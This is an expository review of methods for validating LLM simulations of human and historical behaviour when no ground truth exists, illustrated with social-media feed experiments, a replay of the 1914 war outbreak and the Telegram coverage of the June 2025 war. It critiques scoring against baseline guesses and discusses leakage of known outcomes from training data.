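# Validating language-model simulations of human behaviour without ground truth

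## What these simulations are and why their results are hard to check

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a passage with plausible next words. If a researcher gives it a description of a person and then a question, it will usually answer in something like that person's voice. Since about 2023, a growing number of social scientists have used LLMs in place of human participants. In an LLM simulation, the model produces the answers, choices or conversation of simulated people, and researchers analyse the output much as they would analyse data from real people.

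An agent is one simulated person, group or country, and its persona is the description of whom the model should act as. The simplest simulation is a silicon sample, a set of simulated survey respondents who each fill in a questionnaire alone. More ambitious simulations put many agents in a shared environment, such as a small town or a social network, where they react to each other's actions.

In *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) set the goal of "accurate and verifiable" data that researchers can use as if it came from human subjects. They think the method is already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, and one use they hope for is exploring historical or future counterfactuals, meaning situations that did not happen or have not happened yet. This use is hard to reconcile with the goal of verifiable data. Researchers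 ordinarily verify a simulation by scoring its output against ground truth, an observation of what the real people in question did, and no such observation exists for a counterfactual.

The literature is growing fast. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year alone.

### One simulation, step by step

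Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, built a small imitation of Twitter with 500 agents to study whether a different news feed could get Democrats and Republicans to talk to each other without hostility. Each agent's persona is based on a real respondent to the 2020 American National Election Study, a large nationally representative survey, who reported using Twitter. A script turned the respondent's answers into sentences about age, religion, income, past votes and party ("You are a strong Democrat"). GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that ran the simulation, then generated a name, hobbies and personality traits to fit, so only part of each persona is survey data.

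The program prompts the model each time an agent has to act. The first prompt gave headlines and summaries of news stories from 1 July 2020, from outlets that the survey respondent follows, and told the model to share one story and comment on it in character. The researchers say this date falls just after the model's training text ends, so the text would cover the background to the stories but not what happened next.

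The program then calls up agents one at a time, heavy social media users more often than light ones. The model receives the agent's persona and current feed, and replies with likes or a comment. Each like can change the ranking of posts, and so what the next agent sees. Without this loop, the study would amount to 500 separate interviews. The run stops after roughly a day's worth of activity, when 30% of the agents have liked and commented on posts.

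These agents had no working memory. Törnberg and colleagues list it as a possible extension, and most later designs include it. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026), each prompt also contains the feeds and actions from up to five earlier steps. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual agent as a combination of memory, reflection or summary, planning and communication, often built as prompts that feed into one another.

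The researchers ultimately want a group outcome. Törnberg and colleagues ran the platform with three feeds and measured the toxicity of the text, using an automated tool, and the contact between parties. Their contact index is cross-party interactions minus same-party interactions, divided by the sum of the two. It runs from −1 (all contact is within a party) to 1 (all contact is between parties).

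| Feed | Posts it puts first | Toxicity | Index for comments | Index for likes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed users only | Most likes and comments | 0.09 | −0.89 | −0.97 |
| All users | Most likes and comments | 0.13 | −0.70 | −0.78 |
| All users, "bridging" | Most likes from the party opposed to the author's | 0.07 | 0.33 | −0.18 |

An index of −0.89 means that about one comment in eighteen crossed party lines. Under the bridging feed, about two in three did, and toxicity was lower than under the other two feeds. If real people behave this way, the result is important for anyone who designs a platform.

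The feed in the third row did not exist on Twitter in July 2020, so there is no real conversation to compare with the simulated one. Törnberg and colleagues point out that toxicity under the second feed was close to the average for English-language Twitter messages from the United States. It might be a mistake to read much into that match, given the prompts in the study's appendix.

The instruction for comments is to pick a post that the model's persona would "react to emotionally", and it allows swearing, threats and personal attacks. This wording presumably affects the level of toxicity, so agreement on the level is weak evidence. The comparison between the three feeds is stronger evidence because they all used the same wording, but it still depends on simulated partisans responding to each other as real ones would.

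Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, later built a version in which the agents also choose whom to follow, so the network grows during the run. They used 500 agents and 10,000 steps, ran everything five times, and tried six changes to the platform. Of these, a chronological feed spread attention most evenly. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 when everyone has the same number and approaches 1 when a few accounts have nearly all of them, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. The chronological feed also strengthened the link between partisan extremity and influence. Surprising side effects like this make simulation attractive, but nobody can look up whether they are real. Larooij and Törnberg call validation "a persistent challenge" and offer their findings as a starting point for further inquiry.

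### Missing truth and expensive truth

Ground truth can be absent for several reasons, and they differ in how much hope they leave.

The lack of ground truth is least serious when the simulated event hasn't happened yet. Researchers who simulate next month's election can score the simulation after the vote, provided they wrote the prediction down beforehand. But whoever commissioned the simulation probably wanted an answer before then.

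*SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for simulations that run over long periods, can split one simulated population into two branches, one with a policy and one without. Its limitations section describes these "what if" experiments as the framework's most valuable use, but inherently difficult to validate "because the counterfactual did not happen". Comparing the branches therefore estimates the policy's effect only within the simulation, under the model's assumptions.

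Simulations of events that happened only once are hard to check for a different reason. A record exists, but it shows only one outcome. Suppose a simulated crisis ends in war in 30 runs out of 100, and the real crisis did end in war. That one outcome cannot show whether 30% was too low. A historian can still ask whether the simulated path to war resembles the real one, but that is a different and looser test.

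Sometimes the people being simulated are out of reach. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) collects examples from the literature: hard-to-reach populations, attitudes in the past or future, and riskier versions of designs like the Stanford Prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners. With enough money and patience, researchers could survey a hard-to-reach population, but they can't survey people who have died, and an ethics board will refuse some experiments however well funded they are.

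Finally, much of the output is open-ended text. A real person may comment differently on the same thread on different days, so there is no single correct comment to check a simulated one against. The problem grows with the size of the group, since a simulated society produces a history of posts, friendships and quarrels. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, note that real trajectories to compare with such a history are rarely available.

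In other cases, such as the study by Li and colleagues, ground truth can be collected but is expensive. They gave 13,835 agents feeds of 40 posts and tried three ways of increasing engagement with verified news: adding news posts, moving news posts to the top of the feed, and showing them as if celebrities had posted them. They compared the first with a 2024 field study that also added news to people's feeds. The effects were in the same direction, and the gain per unit of added news was similar. The comparison is loose because the human study measured news watching, while the simulation counted likes, comments, reposts and follows.

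The biggest effect in the simulation came from moving news to the top, which raised its share of all actions from 1.1% to 40.8%. That result had no human benchmark, but researchers could get one by using browser extensions to re-rank people's feeds, as they already do. Li and colleagues present their simulation as a way to choose which designs are worth that expense. In a case like this, the human data is missing because of its cost, and even a small human sample would be better evidence than any indirect check.

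The bridging feed falls between the two. A company could give it to a random selection of users, but they would still be reading posts that everybody else wrote under the old feed. Törnberg and colleagues argue that such trials can show what an algorithm does to individual users but not how it changes the interactions from which public conversation emerges. To observe that, someone would have to switch a whole platform to the new feed or build many small platforms. Nobody can now observe what Twitter would have looked like in July 2020 with a bridging feed.

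### What it would mean to validate a simulation

Engineers and operations researchers faced these questions long before language models, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2012) separates several tasks that people tend to confuse. Verification means checking that the computer program is correct, for example that the bridging feed really does rank posts by likes from the other party. Validation means checking that the model represents the real world accurately enough. It covers the assumptions behind the model (conceptual validity), the data that went into it (data validity) and its output (operational validity). Operational validity matters most here, and a simulation has it when its output is accurate enough for its stated purpose within its stated range of use.

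Calibration means adjusting a simulation, or its output, to match human data already in hand. Törnberg and colleagues did this when they set each agent's activity based on the corresponding survey respondent's reported use of social media. Matching the data used for calibration doesn't test the simulation, because the adjustment guaranteed the match.

Because operational validity depends on purpose, a simulation can be realistic in ways that are irrelevant to the question it is meant to answer. Törnberg and colleagues drew the length of each comment from a distribution fitted to 300,000 real tweets. The simulated comments are therefore about as long as real ones, but this is almost no evidence about whether a bridging feed makes people kinder. The relevant behaviour for that question is how people react to posts from the other side.

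Researchers make a similar mistake when they check agents one at a time and then trust the whole simulation. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) describes this as a common confusion in the field. Even if all five hundred agents are convincing individually, the simulated society will not be if the feed, the order in which agents act or the rules of the platform are wrong. Li and Tao argue that such features of the environment can dominate the result.

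Validation can also be external or internal, and subjective or objective. External validation uses something outside the model, such as human data or human judges, while internal validation examines only the model's own behaviour. Subjective validation relies on someone's impression, and objective validation on a statistical comparison. For example, having a panel rate simulated conversations is external and subjective, while rerunning a simulation with slightly different settings and measuring the change is internal and objective.

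### An old problem in a new kind of model

Agent-based models, in which group patterns arise from the interaction of many individual agents, date back to the early 1970s. In older models, the agents follow hand-written rules. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for instance, households move when too few of their neighbours are like them. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, describe how such models declined in the social sciences after 2010. Modellers often chose rules that seemed sensible but had little data behind them. Small differences in starting conditions could change the outcome. Each model was designed differently, which made comparison difficult. Attempts to reproduce published models almost always failed, and some findings turned out to be the result of software bugs. Even a model that produced the right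 pattern showed only that its rules could be the cause, since other rules might produce the same pattern.

Language models address one old complaint about simulations, that rule-following agents are too crude to pass for people, but do little about the others. Nobody can read the "rules" inside a language model as they can read Schelling's, and the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. The model may reproduce stereotypes of the group it is imitating. Its training data also includes a good deal of social science, so an apparent discovery may be leakage, in which the model repeats a published finding instead of generating it through simulation.

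### What researchers offer as evidence

To find out how the field handles these difficulties, Larooij and Törnberg searched the Scopus database on 27 March 2025 and got 209 hits. They also followed up the references of the papers that passed screening. They kept 35 papers in which several LLM agents interact and that explicitly aim to reproduce human social behaviour. They sorted the evidence in these papers into five kinds and recorded whether each paper used a technique as its main support or as a supplement.

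| Kind of evidence | What the researchers compare the output with | Main | Supplementary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human or human-like judgement | The impressions of experts, crowd-workers or another LLM | 12 | 2 |
| Well-known social patterns | A familiar regularity, such as echo chambers, usually without a numerical benchmark | 14 | 6 |
| Similar models | The output of an earlier simulation | 2 | 5 |
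| Human-generated data | Social media posts, experimental results, historical records | 12 | 4 |
| Internal consistency | The simulation itself, for example under changed settings | 1 | 3 |

The main techniques add up to 41 because some papers had more than one.

Of the 35 papers, 22 relied mainly on subjective assessment, and 15 of those offered nothing else. Only 12 of the 35 used judgement as a main technique, so at least ten of the 22 must have relied on something else, mostly an argument that the simulated society resembled a pattern known from earlier research. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* cites all 22 as using "believability" as their main measure, which wrongly suggests that they all had people rate how lifelike the agents seemed. Resemblance to a known pattern is somewhat better evidence than a general impression, but it is also the evidence most damaged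 by leakage, because the model has probably read about the pattern.

Larooij and Törnberg also found that most of the studies reported a single run. Cost is part of the reason. They estimate that a run with 100 agents, 100 steps and ten interactions per agent at each step takes 100,000 calls to the model, which would cost about $5 at OpenAI's lowest prices in June 2025. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, with ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000.

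One person did all the coding for the review, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have disagreed. The review leaves out silicon samples because these simulated survey respondents answer alone and do not interact. It also stops in March 2025. A broader Scopus search by Taillandier and colleagues in August 2026 retrieved 1,266 records from 2023 onwards. The exact proportions may well have changed since the review, but its five kinds of evidence are still a useful classification.

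Comparison with human data looks like the strongest form of validation. Where the relevant data does not exist, researchers use data from similar cases. They replay a documented event and compare the outcome with the record, or they calibrate a simulation on earlier surveys and experiments and then extrapolate to the new case. How much this proves depends on how similar the cases are. A simulation can also be judged without human data about the event, but a lay reader, a regional expert and a second language model are likely to identify different things. Comparison with an earlier simulation requires that someone has validated that simulation too.

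Researchers can always run internal checks, whatever the reason ground truth is missing. They can test whether a simulated person's answers are consistent with each other and with its later actions, or whether a study's conclusion holds under a reworded prompt or a different model. Larooij and Törnberg consider such tests closer to verification than to validation, because a simulation can be stable and still be wrong about people. The tests are more informative when a simulation fails them than when it passes. If the advantage of a bridging feed disappears when someone rephrases the instructions, there was no finding to validate.

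## Replaying documented events and comparing the outcome with the record

Researchers who want to simulate a new crisis can first run the same program on a past one. If agents whose only information is the situation in June 1914 produce something like the outbreak of war that August, that is a reason to trust the program more. How much more depends on which facts the researchers chose to score and how well a guess would have scored on them.

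A replay has six steps:

1. Choose an event with a good record. *From Script to Stage* (2025) uses the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, for its rich data, clear timeline, identifiable decision points and traceable outcome.
2. Code the record, which means turning it into facts that a program can score, such as who declared war on whom by a certain date.
3. Describe the situation at the start of the event to the agents, and leave out everything that came later.
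4. Run the simulation many times, to see how much the outcome varies.
5. Score each run against the coded record.
6. Work out what a trivial guess would score, for comparison.

### Eight countries in the summer of 1914

*War and Peace (WarAgent)* (Hua, Fan and colleagues, 2023) presents what the researchers describe as the first simulation of historical events with LLM agents. In the First World War simulation, eight agents each represent a country: Britain, France, the German Empire, Austria-Hungary, Russia, Serbia, the Ottoman Empire and the United States. Each country's profile covers its leadership, military, resources, history, main policies and public morale. The researchers replaced the countries' names and altered some details to make the model less likely to recognise the war and repeat what happened.

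Each run starts with the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. In every round, all eight agents act at once. They can wait, mobilise, declare war, send a message, or propose and answer alliances, non-intervention treaties and peace agreements. A separate "secretary" agent checks each plan for basic logic (a country can't accept an alliance that nobody offered). Some actions are public and others are visible only to the country concerned, so each agent sees only some of what happens. Before the next round, the program summarises the current wars, treaties and mobilisations in a short paragraph for the prompt.

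Hua and colleagues simulated the outbreak of the First World War seven times each with GPT-4, Claude-2 and GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since replaced. A world war broke out in every run. They scored the runs after six rounds against a record of events from 28 June to 4 August 1914, taken from Wikipedia.

For wars and mobilisations they used the Jaccard index, which compares two sets by dividing the number of items they share by the number of items in either:

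J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Their coded record has five pairs of countries at war: Austria-Hungary and Serbia, Russia and Austria-Hungary, Germany and Serbia, Russia and Germany, and France and Germany. They describe one GPT-4 run in detail, chosen because it had the most declarations of war. It includes all five pairs and adds Britain and Germany. Of the six pairs that appear in either the run or the record, five appear in both, so the run scores 5/6, or 0.83. The seven GPT-4 runs averaged 0.546, so this example overstates how well the simulation matched the record on average.

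The sixth pair is odd, because Britain really did declare war on Germany on 4 August 1914. That date is inside the window, yet the pair is missing from the coded record and counts as an error. The record also has two wars that began only on 6 August, when Austria-Hungary declared war on Russia and Serbia declared war on Germany. The score of this one run changes a good deal with the choice of record:

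| Coded record, for these eight countries | Items in the record | Score of the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The list that Hua and colleagues used | 5 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Wars declared by 4 August | 4 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Wars declared by 6 August | 6 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| Wars declared by 6 August, counting who declared war on whom | 6 | 2/10 = 0.20 |

The last row is so low because the simulation got some declarations of war backwards. In the simulation, Russia and France declared war on Germany, Russia also declared war on Austria-Hungary, and Germany declared war on Serbia. This would be a poor replay for a historian who wants to know who started the war.

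Coding also determines which mistakes go uncounted. The simulated United States signed at least one non-intervention treaty in every GPT-4 run. These treaties have no counterpart in 1914, but they don't lower the simulation's score because treaties aren't scored.

### What a guess would have scored

Hua and colleagues compare the models with each other but not with a guess. The guesses are easy to work out from their coded record:

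| First World War | GPT-4 | Claude-2 | GPT-3.5 | A simple guess | Score of the guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alliances | 77.78 | 60.69 | 43.28 | Nobody forms an alliance | 97.43 |
| War declarations | 54.60 | 16.76 | 7.83 | Britain, France, Russia and Serbia each fight Germany and Austria-Hungary | 62.50 |
| Mobilisation | 92.09 | 97.96 | 78.06 | All eight mobilise | 87.50 |

Mobilisation is the simplest case. In the coded record, every country except the United States had mobilised, so guessing that all eight did scores 87.5. GPT-4 scored 92.09, less than five points higher. Claude-2 did best on this measure, although Hua and colleagues call its declarations of war random. They also replayed the Warring States period in ancient China, where the record has all seven states mobilised. GPT-4 scored 100 there, as would a guess that every state mobilised.

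The alliance score has a stranger problem. Hua and colleagues treat alliances as dividing the countries into blocs, and use a measure called mutual information, which is how much a country's bloc in the simulation reveals about its bloc in the record. In 1914 the blocs had four members (Britain, France, Russia, Serbia), three (Germany, Austria-Hungary, the Ottoman Empire) and one (the United States). The highest possible value is the entropy of that division:

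−(4/8 ln 4/8 + 3/8 ln 3/8 + 1/8 ln 1/8) = 0.9743

In a separate test for memory, agents with real country names reproduced the historical alliances, and all three models scored exactly 97.43. The published figures therefore seem to be mutual information multiplied by 100, not percentages. Mutual information does not penalise splitting a bloc into pieces. If no country ever forms an alliance, each one is its own bloc. Knowing the simulated bloc then identifies the country, and therefore its real bloc, so the score is again 97.43. Outside the memory test, GPT-4 scored lower than a simulation with no alliances would. A version of the measure that corrects for chance would give the simulation with no alliances a score of zero.

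War declarations are the most informative of the three. Crudely guessing that all 28 possible pairs go to war scores 5/28, or 17.9%, which is higher than Claude-2 or GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scores three times as high, at 54.60%, so its agents picked out the right enemies much more often than chance. The guess in the table scores higher still, at 5/8, or 62.5%, but it requires knowing the two camps of 1914.

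### A trigger with no crisis in it

One experiment works as a negative control, a run in which the outcome should not appear. Hua and colleagues replaced the assassination with the sentence "Today is sunny, and nothing special happened" and ran GPT-4 three times. No war broke out, so the program does not produce a world war on every input. But with only three runs, a program that started a war 60% of the time would still produce no wars about 6% of the time.

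By the fifth round, however, all eight countries had mobilised, including the United States. The usual alliances had also formed, with Britain, France, Russia and Serbia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Scored against the record of 1914, these sunny-day runs would get 87.5 for mobilisation and, if no other alliances formed, the full 97.43 for alliances, so neither score distinguishes the July crisis from no crisis. The instructions may be partly responsible, since they tell the agents that they are playing a virtual war game and should help their country win and survive.

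Two invented triggers gave intermediate results. War followed in one of three runs after a naval incident between Britain and Germany, and in two of three after a clash between Austria-Hungary and Russia over the Dardanelles. Hua and colleagues conclude that a conflict like the First World War "was bound to occur eventually", because tension rose even without a trigger, but this evidence comes from only three runs, none of which led to war.

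### Other crises and battles

A biased program can look accurate if its bias matches the outcome of the event it replays, as a bias towards war would for 1914 and a bias towards peace would for 1962. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) treats the Cuban Missile Crisis as a game of at most four moves and compares 60 runs with a coded sequence of limited coercion, public pushback combined with private signals, an exchange of assurances, and withdrawal. De-escalation was the last move in 93% of the runs. A program that always answered "de-escalate" would score 100% on that measure, so the order of the earlier moves is better evidence than the ending. Replaying 1914 and 1962 with the same program and instructions, along with some crises that few people remember because they fizzled out, would be more convincing still.

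Numerical outcomes are harder to match by luck. *BattleAgent* (Lin, Hua and colleagues, 2024) simulated four medieval battles, five times with each of three models, and compared the casualties with historical estimates. GPT-4, acting as an observer, estimated the losses in each clash. For Poitiers in 1356, the GPT-4 runs gave roughly 4,000 to 6,000 French losses, compared with about 4,500 in the record, but nearly 2,000 English losses, compared with about 40.

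GPT-4's simulation of the Battle of Falkirk (1298) came very close to the record, with about 2,000 dead on each side. Lin and colleagues consider this a good result, and it might be, but GPT-4 also put English losses near 2,000 at Poitiers, where that figure was wrong by a factor of fifty. The model may tend to produce a figure of about this size for any battle, in which case the match at Falkirk would be a coincidence. It is hard to tell from four battles.

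### Online movements and the curve of opinion

Social media leave a much more detailed record than a diplomatic crisis, because every post has a time and an author. In *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change*, Mou, Wei and Huang (2024) used Twitter data on #MeToo, the reaction to the overturning of Roe v. Wade, and Black Lives Matter. Their system, HiSim, simulates 1,000 users for each event, using GPT-3.5 for the 300 most influential and active users and simple mathematical rules for the other 700. Under one such rule, a user moves towards another opinion only if it is already close to their own.

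Every user has an attitude between −1 and 1, which starts at the value that software estimated from the real user's tweets. Mou and colleagues then compare the simulated population with the real one over 14 steps, using four measures:

- the average attitude, measured by its distance from neutral (they call this bias);
- the spread of attitudes, measured by the standard deviation (diversity);
- the correlation between the simulated and real curves of average attitude over time;
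- the distance between those curves after dynamic time warping, which stretches the time axis so that a curve with the right shape isn't penalised heavily for being a little early or late.

For each movement, Mou and colleagues fitted the rules to one event and tested them on a separate one. They also ran five different sets of rules alone for all 1,000 users, which gives 15 comparisons between a population with LLM agents and one without. Adding LLM agents improved both curve measures in all 15 comparisons and the spread in 13, but brought the average attitude closer to the real one in only seven. They attribute this to the model's tendency to write posts with a clear stance, which pushes the average up.

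Adding LLM agents consistently improves the match with the real curves, but the size of the gain depends on the rules. For Roe v. Wade, the best set of rules reached a correlation of 0.73 alone and 0.76 with LLM agents, while the worst set alone had −0.78, so choosing good rules mattered far more than adding a language model. For #MeToo, the gain was larger, with the best correlation rising from 0.48 for rules alone to 0.72 with LLM agents. Some of the improvement may come from descriptions of real news events, which the LLM agents read but a mathematical rule cannot use.

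High accuracy for individual users can mislead in the same way as the mobilisation score. For #MeToo, the agents took the right stance 97% of the time, but their F1 score, which gives more weight to rare categories than accuracy does, was 0.34. If that score averages the three stances (support, neutral and oppose) equally, a program that assigned everyone the most common stance would score almost the same on both measures.

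*S3* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) simulated how news of two controversies spread on social media, one about gender discrimination and one about nuclear energy, with networks of 8,563 and 17,945 real users. The researchers counted how many users had heard the news at each step and compared the curve with two old models of spreading. In the linear threshold model, people pass something on once enough of their contacts have done so. In the independent cascade model, each contact has a fixed chance of passing it on.

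| Dataset | Model | Squared error (lower is better) | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear energy | Linear threshold | 0.081 | 0.965 |
| Nuclear energy | Independent cascade | 0.075 | 0.971 |
| Nuclear energy | LLM agents | 0.103 | 0.967 |
| Gender discrimination | Linear threshold | 0.065 | 0.982 |
| Gender discrimination | Independent cascade | 0.074 | 0.966 |
| Gender discrimination | LLM agents | 0.051 | 0.996 |

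The LLM agents had the smallest error on one dataset and the largest on the other. The correlations are weak evidence of accuracy, because the number of people who have heard something can only go up, and any two rising curves will correlate strongly. Opinions and emotions can move both ways, so they make a better test. On opinion, a neural network trained on half the data had a third of the LLM agents' error (0.060 against 0.182). On emotion, the LLM agents had slightly less error than the network (0.051 against 0.060). They also needed no training on the events, which is an advantage when there is no earlier data to train on.

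Later replays have had mixed results. *LLMs are Introvert* (2025) replays three real online events over seven time steps and reports that the simulated attitudes became slightly more biased and less diverse than the real ones. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2026), Composta, Fontana and colleagues tried to reproduce who talks to whom. They gave 100 agents party preferences, activity levels and toxicity levels from Twitter data on the 2022 Italian election and let them interact for 21 simulated days. They ran the simulation ten times for each combination of model, starting network and feed, with two options for each.

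They then correlated the share of replies that supporters of each coalition sent to their own side with the share in the real data. For the smaller model with the standard feed, the median correlation was 0.85. But Italy had only four coalitions in this dataset, so each correlation was calculated from four points and had to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. About 91% of these correlations were not significant, and the same was true of 66% of those for replies between coalitions and 97–98% of those for toxicity. The set-up may also have raised the 0.85, because the researchers copied the sizes of the coalitions from the data, and even agents who replied at random would send more replies to their own side if it was large.

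To study changes of opinion, Composta and colleagues compared the agents with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a formula from 1990. It makes a person's next opinion a mixture of other people's current opinions and the person's own first one:

xᵢ(t+1) = sᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − sᵢ) xᵢ(0)

Here sᵢ is how open person i is to influence, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives to person j. The agents and the formula produced broadly similar curves, both drifting towards neutral, although the agents changed in sudden jumps. This agreement between two models doesn't show whether Italians changed their minds that way. Composta and colleagues say that the weak correlations reflect a short, exploratory simulation and shouldn't count as a failure of the method. Longer runs might well produce stronger correlations, but nobody has shown this yet.

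### A replay of the June 2025 war on Telegram

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) took more care than most to compare their simulation fairly with the simple models. They collected about a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels between March and August 2025. They built and tuned the simulation on data from March to May, then replayed June to August, a period that included the twelve-day war between Iran and Israel. An LLM simulates 100 of the channels, using each channel's description, old posts and usual posting times. The program also feeds in the real messages of 20 official and state-media channels. The researchers did not state in any prompt that a war had started or that anyone should post more.

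The simplest comparison model posts at each channel's usual rate. A "reactive" one posts more whenever the official channels do, by an amount the researchers fitted to the spring data. It therefore responds to the same news as the LLM agents, but only to the volume of that news.

| June to August 2025 | LLM agents | Reactive model | Real channels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with real daily messages about the conflict | 0.86 | 0.64 | 1 |
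| Volume on first day of war, relative to the week before | 2.2 | 1.4 | 10.6 |
| Share of messages about the conflict | 52% | 22% | 27% |
| Share of forwarded messages that reach four or more channels | 3.2% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Overlap with real forwarding links | 22% | 43% | 100% |

The agents followed the course of the war better than the reactive model, which is good evidence that they responded to the content of the news, but they still missed most of the initial surge. The simple models were closer to the real mix of topics and to who forwards from whom, largely because they reuse each channel's old posts and habits. The LLM agents might be preferable for predicting when attention will rise, but the simple model is probably better for predicting which channels will carry a story. The full replay with LLM agents is a single run, so it can't show how much the numbers would vary between runs.

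After the replay showed that the agents talked about the conflict too much, Antonakaki and Ioannidis changed the example posts in the prompts. By then, the held-out summer data was no longer completely unseen. The researchers tested the change on spring data only and openly reported both versions. The new version raised the first-day jump to 3.0.

It is also useful to compare a simulation with the same language model answering directly, without simulated people. Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SocietyBench*, gave models the first part of five real events, with altered names and dates, and asked what would happen next and when. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 50 out of 100, as does guessing the middle of the period for every date. GPT-5.5 did best of six models, with 75.0. The researchers also tested MiroFish, a forecasting system that runs a simulated social network,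 using Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro as its language model. It scored 63.1, while Doubao alone scored 63.4, so the simulated network did not improve the forecasts in this test. Few replays include this comparison, although it takes little extra computing.

### Matching a familiar pattern

A looser kind of replay aims to reproduce a known social pattern rather than a particular event. Li and colleagues distinguish simulations of this kind from those that match the attitudes of real users over time. Echo chambers are a common choice of pattern. Mou and colleagues measured how similar an agent's posts were to the posts it saw from accounts it followed. The similarity tended to rise during the run, which they took as validation.

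It is hard to say what result would have counted as a failure, because there is no human benchmark for how fast the similarity should rise. The agents' follow links come from real Twitter users, who presumably already followed people they agreed with, so part of the echo chamber was there at the start. LLM agents also tend to write alike. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that posts in their simulation were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones. Rising similarity could therefore mean that all agents are converging on one style, whoever they follow. Comparing agents with accounts they do not follow would help to distinguish this general convergence from an echo chamber.

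Antonakaki and Ioannidis cite earlier work in which LLM agents that could choose their own connections formed scale-free networks, where a few accounts have very many connections and most have hardly any. This raises a similar issue, because new users may simply follow whoever is already popular, which produces the same network shape without any human-like judgement.

In the Telegram replay, as in the record, attention jumped when war broke out and a few messages spread very widely. But the simulated jump was about a fifth the size of the real one, and widely forwarded messages were three times as common as in the record. A researcher who checked only for the two patterns would have missed both errors.

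### One history out of many possible ones

Even a perfect coded record describes only one course of events, and events might have gone differently. If one program produces war in 1914 in every run and another produces it in half of them, the real war favours the first program by only two to one. A single outcome is more useful for ruling programs out. If a program produced no war in a thousand runs, the real war would be strong evidence against it. Seven runs would be too few, because a program with a 30% chance of war per run would still produce none about 8% of the time.

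Averaging the score over runs makes matters worse because it rewards certainty. If the real chance of war in the summer of 1914 was 60%, a faithful simulation would produce peace in 40% of its runs and lose points for each of them, while one that always produced war would get full marks. Hua and colleagues wanted to investigate whether the war was avoidable, but their scoring favours a simulation in which war is inevitable.

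Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado (2026), in *Deterministic Narrative Gravity*, object that small random differences early in a historical simulation can change everything after them, so nobody can reproduce the run. They removed the randomness from a simulated scene between a warrior and a blacksmith in Iron Age Iberia and got identical text on repeated runs, though the text still changed on a different type of graphics card. Repeatability lets other researchers audit a run, but it does not show that the simulation is accurate. It also reduces the simulation to a single path, and there is no record of what the blacksmith said to compare that path with.

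Researchers can also replay a rule-based model, which they can run more than once, instead of a historical event. In one experiment, *SocioVerse2* has LLM agents make the decisions in classic rule-based models. The baseline is how closely two runs of the rule-based model agree with each other, and the researchers expect the LLM runs to agree with the model almost as closely. Historical events happen only once, so they provide no such baseline. However, agreement with a rule-based model is only as valuable as the model's rules.

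The most promising remedy is to use many events, because a program that always predicts war will be wrong about the crises that ended peacefully. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, compares its agents' actions with territorial disputes between superpowers from 1945 to 2015 in the International Crisis Behavior dataset. The match is looser, because most of those disputes were between rivals, while the simulated one is between allies.

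Validation needs several separate events, because answers about the same event tend to be right or wrong together. Wang and colleagues have more than 25,000 yes-or-no questions in each language, but all of them come from five events. GPT-5.5 beat Kimi-K2.5 by 21.4 points at dating later developments in the American tariff dispute, but lost to it by 3.8 points on the same task for a harassment case at a Chinese university library. A replay of the library case alone would therefore have favoured Kimi-K2.5.

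## Telling simulation from memory in tests on past events

Testing a simulation on many past events helps little if the model's training data includes their outcomes. The agents may reach the right outcome because the model memorised it, which would not help in simulating a new crisis. This leakage is hard to rule out because a model can give the same answer whether it recalls the outcome or infers it.

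### How the answer gets in

Recall of past events is easy to demonstrate. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any market data. The rank correlation between its answers and the real moves was 0.69, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ranking. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always naming the more common direction.

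A model's recall of published findings, such as echo chambers, is harder to detect than its recall of an event. A general finding has no names or dates for researchers to hide, and a model may recognise a classic experiment from its design alone.

Researchers can also introduce hindsight through the prompt or the persona. In the First World War simulation by Hua and colleagues, the profiles describe the United States as isolationist and averse to war, Germany's foreign policy as aggressive, and France as eager to avenge the loss of Alsace-Lorraine. These descriptions are defensible, but historians chose to emphasise these traits knowing what happened next. The prompt also states as fact that Serbia sent the assassins. In July 1914 that was an Austrian accusation, which Serbia denied. Even a model that had never read about the war could predict much of what happened from this material.

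Badly dated information has the same effect. Wang tested a simple trading rule that uses no language model. It buys a share for a day after good company news and bets against it after bad news. When Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But 178 headlines came out after the market had closed, so the rule traded on them before they were published. When Wang matched headlines by the minute of publication and made trades at the next opening, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

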